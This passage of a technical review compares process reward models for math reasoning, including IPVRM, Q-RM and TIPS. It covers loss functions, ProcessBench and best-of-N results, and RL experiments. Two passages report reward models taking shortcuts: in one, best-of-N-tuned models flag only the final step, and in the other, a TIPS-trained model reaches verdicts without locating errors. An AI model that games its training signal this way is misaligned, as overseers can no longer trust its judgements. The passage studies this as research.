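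These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled test on smaller models. Their large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. When trained on the same solutions, models given step labels did better than models given outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so learning that one more solution is wrong adds little, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is. They think Uesato and colleagues saw a smaller difference in final answers because that study had far fewer step labels.

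Lightman and colleagues measured how often a model chose a right answer, not how often it found a mistake. Results on ProcessBench show that human step labels also help with finding mistakes. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the human step labels in PRM800K, and it averaged 56.5 across the benchmark's four datasets. The best of five existing open process reward models averaged 42.1.

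### Training on every prefix

Both of these earlier studies trained the outcome reward model by applying the final label at many points in each solution. Implicit process reward models usually receive the label only once, for the total log-ratio of the whole response. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this creates a mismatch, because training constrains only the total but researchers then use the model to score single steps. Those steps may earn reward for formatting or other features that merely accompany success.

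Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every token. Let $q_t$ be the log-ratio reward of the first $t$ tokens. Because such sums tend to grow with length, IPVRM divides by the number of tokens:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{q_t}{t} = \frac{\beta}{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}.$$

For a response of $T$ tokens, with $l = 1$ if its answer is right and $l = 0$ if it is wrong, the loss is

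$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,l\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big].$$

The margin $m$ is 5 in the experiments, so training pushes $\bar v_t$ above 5 throughout a correct solution and below −5 throughout a wrong one. For a prefix of a correct solution, the loss is 5.01 when $\bar v_t = 0$ and 0.13 when $\bar v_t = 7$.

### Why the final outcome is a fair label for a prefix

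This loss labels B's correct first line "wrong" and gives the label "right" to the faulty line in the solution that recovers. Gao and colleagues intend these labels to describe what happened after the prefix. Both would be mistakes if they described the steps themselves. Each label is one sample of how the policy finishes from that point, and the average of many such samples is the prefix's value.

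Suppose the policy writes 1,000 solutions that begin with the baker's first line. About 780 succeed, so the first line receives 780 "right" labels and 220 "wrong" ones. The correct second line appears in 800 solutions, of which 760 succeed, and the faulty second line appears in the other 200, of which 20 succeed. Without a margin, the predictions that minimise the loss are 0.78 for the first line, 0.95 for the correct second line and 0.10 for the faulty one, which are the values of the three prefixes.

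The actual training data differ from this in having equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. For each problem, Gao and colleagues sampled five solutions, checked the answers, and kept one right and one wrong solution if they had both. They used no human preferences. This balancing changes the best predictions in the example to 0.50, 0.84 and 0.03. Their order stays the same because balancing multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every prefix of a problem.

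Long prefixes almost never repeat in real data, so each has only one label and the model has to generalise from similar text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the label is also noisy when a solution recovers from an error, but they accept the noise to get a training signal at every token.

The margin makes the scores harder to read as probabilities. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10, so a ten-token prefix reaches a score of 5 only if the trained model gives it about 148 ($e^5$) times the probability the reference model does. That ratio averages 1 over the reference model's ten-token prefixes, so fewer than one in a hundred of them can reach a score of 5. Outside the training set, the model must separate right from wrong mostly by lowering the scores of wrong solutions. Gao and colleagues likewise describe the score as separating successes from failures, not as a calibrated probability.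 But removing the margin lowered the average F1 of their smallest model from 39.1 to 37.0.

### Error localisation and best-of-N selection

Gao and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model from the same starting models, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench for the smallest and largest starting models. It also gives the average accuracy of best-of-N selection on MATH-500 and Minerva-Math, with 4, 16 or 64 solutions to choose from. EndoRM takes its token scores from the fine-tuned language model without any reward training.

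| Reward model | Qwen3-0.6B, F1 | Qwen3-0.6B, best-of-N | Qwen3-8B, F1 | Qwen3-8B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 21.2% | 30.8 | 40.5% |
| DPO | 27.8 | 26.3% | 42.4 | 46.7% |
| Implicit process reward model | 25.4 | 25.1% | 42.2 | 46.7% |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 27.1% | 45.3 | 47.3% |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1% | 45.6 | 46.8% |

Choosing solutions and finding errors are evidently different skills. With the smallest model, EndoRM was the worst at choosing solutions but better at finding errors than DPO and the implicit process reward model, which were both trained on outcome labels. With the largest model, four methods were within 0.6 points of each other in best-of-N selection, but their F1 scores differed by up to 3.4 points.

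Selection checks only the final answer, so a model can choose well even if it marks the wrong step as the error. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in four published process reward models, including two implicit ones released with PRIME. When they used these models to choose among eight solutions, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the chosen responses. They conclude that tuning a process reward model for best-of-N selection can produce something close to an outcome reward model.

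Q-RM's results complicate Gao and colleagues' diagnosis. Q-RM learns from pairs of complete solutions, without prefix labels, yet it nearly matched IPVRM on both Qwen models. Training on whole responses therefore can't be the only reason DPO and the implicit process reward model did badly. Q-RM scores tokens separately from the probability of writing them, which may matter as much. It did less well on Llama 3.2-1B, however, with an F1 of 27.3 compared with IPVRM's 34.0.

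### Scoring a step or a prefix

IPVRM also did better on ProcessBench with a score other than the one it was trained on. For the results in the table, Gao and colleagues scored each step by adding up the log-ratios within it. When they used the log-ratio of the whole prefix instead, as earlier work had done, average F1 on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 39.1 to 32.1 for IPVRM, from 27.8 to 23.2 for DPO, and from 25.4 to 23.8 for the implicit process reward model. IPVRM kept its lead, but some of its success in the table comes from the choice of step score.

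This is probably because a prefix score changes slowly. Suppose the first 200 tokens of a solution have an average score of +2, and a faulty step of 30 tokens then averages −5. The average over all 230 tokens is still +1.1, so a cut-off at zero would miss the error. The step's own total is −150, which is easy to spot.

A step's total isn't an advantage, though. If the average score stays at +2, a 20-token step gets a total of +40 even though the model's estimate of success hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues note that the change in their summed score isn't a change in probability. The change can flag suspicious text, but its size doesn't show how much the step helped or hurt.

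### A change of format between training and test

Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned each language model on reasoning divided into labelled actions such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, then trained the reward models on solutions in that style. ProcessBench solutions are written in ordinary paragraphs. The best-of-N test used the labelled style, so it was easier than ProcessBench in this respect too.

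The change of format makes low F1 scores difficult to interpret, because log-ratio rewards are sensitive to wording. Gao and colleagues present the change as a useful test of whether a reward model has learned more than surface patterns, but DPO might still find errors reasonably well in solutions like those it was trained on. Human labels on a few hundred of those solutions would show whether it does, and they don't report any.

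IPVRM's lead over the implicit process reward model shrank from 13.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B to 3.4 on Qwen3-8B. A larger model may already be good enough at mathematics to detect errors despite the weaker training signal. But on the two Llama models the lead grew with size, from 6.1 points with 1 billion parameters to 8.3 with 3 billion. Qwen3-8B was also fine-tuned differently, by training only a small set of added weights, so size wasn't the only difference. On MATH problems, both methods scored 47.8 with Qwen3-8B.

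Small models can learn to find errors if the labels show where the errors are. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on solutions in which four other language models had marked the faulty tokens. On faulty solutions to MATH-500 problems, its F1 rose from 9.9 to 63.6. This F1 measures overlap with tokens marked by GPT-5 and o3, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench scores. Still, this large an improvement suggests that the weak results from outcome labels are due more to the labels than to model size.

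### Early and late prefixes

Gao and colleagues also varied how much each prefix of a solution counted in IPVRM's loss. One version weighted the last prefixes most heavily, and another weighted the first most heavily. The table shows the results for two small models, with best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 only.

| Emphasis in training | Qwen3-0.6B, F1 | Qwen3-0.6B, best-of-N | Llama 3.2-1B, F1 | Llama 3.2-1B, best-of-N |
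|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late prefixes | 37.2 | 46.5% | 32.4 | 15.3% |
| Equal weight | 39.1 | 45.2% | 34.0 | 14.3% |
| Early prefixes | 40.1 | 43.1% | 35.3 | 14.2% |

On both models, emphasising the end of a solution improved selection and worsened error localisation, while emphasising the beginning did the opposite, though the differences are small. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the comparison between methods, because the data, the network and the form of the loss stayed the same.

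The trade-off makes sense. Near the end of a solution, a model can often predict the outcome from the answer itself, and selection requires only that prediction. Early on there is no answer yet, so the model has to learn which kinds of reasoning tend to fail. Early detection also helps on ProcessBench because many first errors occur in the opening steps.

### Reinforcement learning with the step scores

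Step rewards should be more useful for training a policy if they locate errors more accurately. Gao and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. They also tested an extension called DistRL, which uses IPVRM to reward or penalise other likely tokens at each position as well as the one the policy generated. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight responses per problem.

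| Training signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.6% | 28.7% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Checked answers only | 14.5% | 33.5% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Checked answers and DPO scores | 14.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked answers and IPVRM scores | 16.3% | 36.3% | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| The same with DistRL | 16.7% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 10.3% |
| PRIME | 15.2% | 34.4% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
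| REINFORCE with Q-RM | 13.7% | 33.4% | 4.2% | 9.2% |

On Qwen3-0.6B, adding DPO's step scores to the reward gave worse results than training on checked answers alone. The same happened on Llama 3.2-3B, where the policy ended up worse than it started. Poor step scores can therefore do harm even when the reward still includes checked answers.

IPVRM's scores helped on all four models, though by only 0.1 points on Llama 3.2-3B. But locating errors accurately doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve a policy. Q-RM nearly matched IPVRM on ProcessBench for three of the four models, yet policies trained with it never did better than those trained on checked answers alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Q-RM was paired with a different reinforcement learning algorithm and stayed fixed while IPVRM kept learning.

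That continued learning accounts for much of IPVRM's advantage. As the policy improves, most of its answers to easy problems are right, and a reward model trained on them without adjustment soon did no better than chance. Gao and colleagues therefore gave more weight to whichever result was rarer. If a policy solves a problem three times out of four, each wrong solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each right one 0.25. They also shifted the boundary between good and bad scores according to the problem's difficulty. On Qwen3-0.6B with DistRL, replacing the implicit process reward model with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%. The two adjustments raised it further to 16.7%, so they contributed nearly two-thirds of the total gain and training on prefixes contributed the rest.

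Gao and colleagues tested the token scores directly by stopping solutions at random points, taking the five most likely next tokens, and having the policy complete the solution once from each. Across 2,500 branches, the correlation between a token's score and the final result was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A single completion is a very noisy measure of one token's effect, so even perfect scores would have had a low correlation. Still, the test provides no evidence that the scores identify which tokens improve the chance of success. Gao and colleagues describe the scores as a local training signal, not an estimate of long-term reward.

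### TIPS: step judgements from a model that reasons

A reward model can also explain its judgement in words before giving it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called TIPS. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if this final prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step marks.

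GRPO then compares several such reviews of the same solution and makes everything in the successful ones more likely, including the step marks. A review that finds the real mistake is more likely to end in the correct verdict, so careful checking should become more common. Training used 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, labelled by checking their answers.

The table compares 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In the best-of-8 test, each model chose among the same eight solutions to each problem. The "thinking" version writes longer reasoning than the "instruct" version.

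| Reward model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit process reward model, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| Instruct model, prompted only | 63.8 | 71.6% |
| Instruct model with TIPS | 77.7 | 72.8% |
| Thinking model, prompted only | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Thinking model with TIPS | 85.2 | 73.3% |

With the same 3,200 solutions that TIPS used, the implicit process reward model scored only 26.7. For comparison, o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 87.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to find the first error.

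The gains in error localisation and ranking also differed widely for the thinking model. TIPS raised its F1 by 24.9 points but its best-of-8 accuracy by only 0.5.

Much of TIPS's success comes from abilities the model already had. The instruct model scored 63.8 before any training as a reward model, which is higher than every IPVRM result. It could already recognize mistakes, so training on outcome labels only had to make its checking more reliable. This is much easier than recovering step scores from outcome labels alone. The drawback is that a TIPS review ran to about 1,800 tokens, while IPVRM scores every token of a solution without writing anything.

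Fan and colleagues found that the improvement depended on the written reasoning. When they had the instruct model output only the labels, training raised F1 by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. But without the reasoning, the model gave almost the same response every time, and GRPO can't learn from identical responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning helped by improving the checks or by making the responses more varied.

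They also considered whether TIPS just makes the model better at mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the instruct model's accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition from 53.3% to 55.8% but slightly lowered its F1, to 62.8. TIPS left AIME accuracy unchanged and raised F1 to 77.7.

### When a correct verdict doesn't require finding the error

Fan and colleagues give a theoretical argument that accurate verdicts require information about the steps. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation before it starts to reason. They prove that

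$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning adds about the step labels. The terms on the right are the initial uncertainty about the outcome, the uncertainty implied by the model's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty that would remain if the step labels were known. If these are 1, 0.47 (for a 10% error rate) and 0.2 bits, the reasoning must add at least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

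The bound doesn't guarantee that this information includes the location of the error. Reasoning that established only that something was wrong would also be informative about the step labels, because it would rule out all of them being "correct".

This happened when Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS. The model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its F1 peaked early and then declined. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both. They suggest that the weaker model had found a shortcut to the verdict, and they recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the reviews start getting shorter.

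Two annotators with doctoral-level training also examined 60 reviews by the instruct model. The model located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 of those it also explained the error accurately.

### Tests beyond checked answers

None of these studies tests whether a model trained on human preferences over open-ended text can find the faulty sentence in a response. The human labels in ProcessBench and PRM800K are for mathematics, and the outcome-trained reward models learned from checked answers. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusions to tasks with a reliable checker. They say that IPVRM would need labels from either a fixed reward model or costly human feedback for creative writing.

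The closest evidence comes from agents that search for information and use software tools. Fan and colleagues trained three models with TIPS on such tasks and measured how often the models found the first error in an agent's actions. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, from 43.7% to 49.1% and from 41.5% to 46.0%. The gains were much smaller than in mathematics, and the third model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often fails because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so no single step is clearly wrong.

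Open-ended text has the same difficulty. A reader may reject a summary because it leaves out the main point, even if every sentence in it is true. A false sentence early in a summary also doesn't make the later sentences false, so finding only the first error would miss much of what matters. Researchers could test this by training a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then having other people mark every unsupported sentence and important omission in a new set. They could check the sentence scores against the marked sentences, but not against the omissions, which have no sentence to score.
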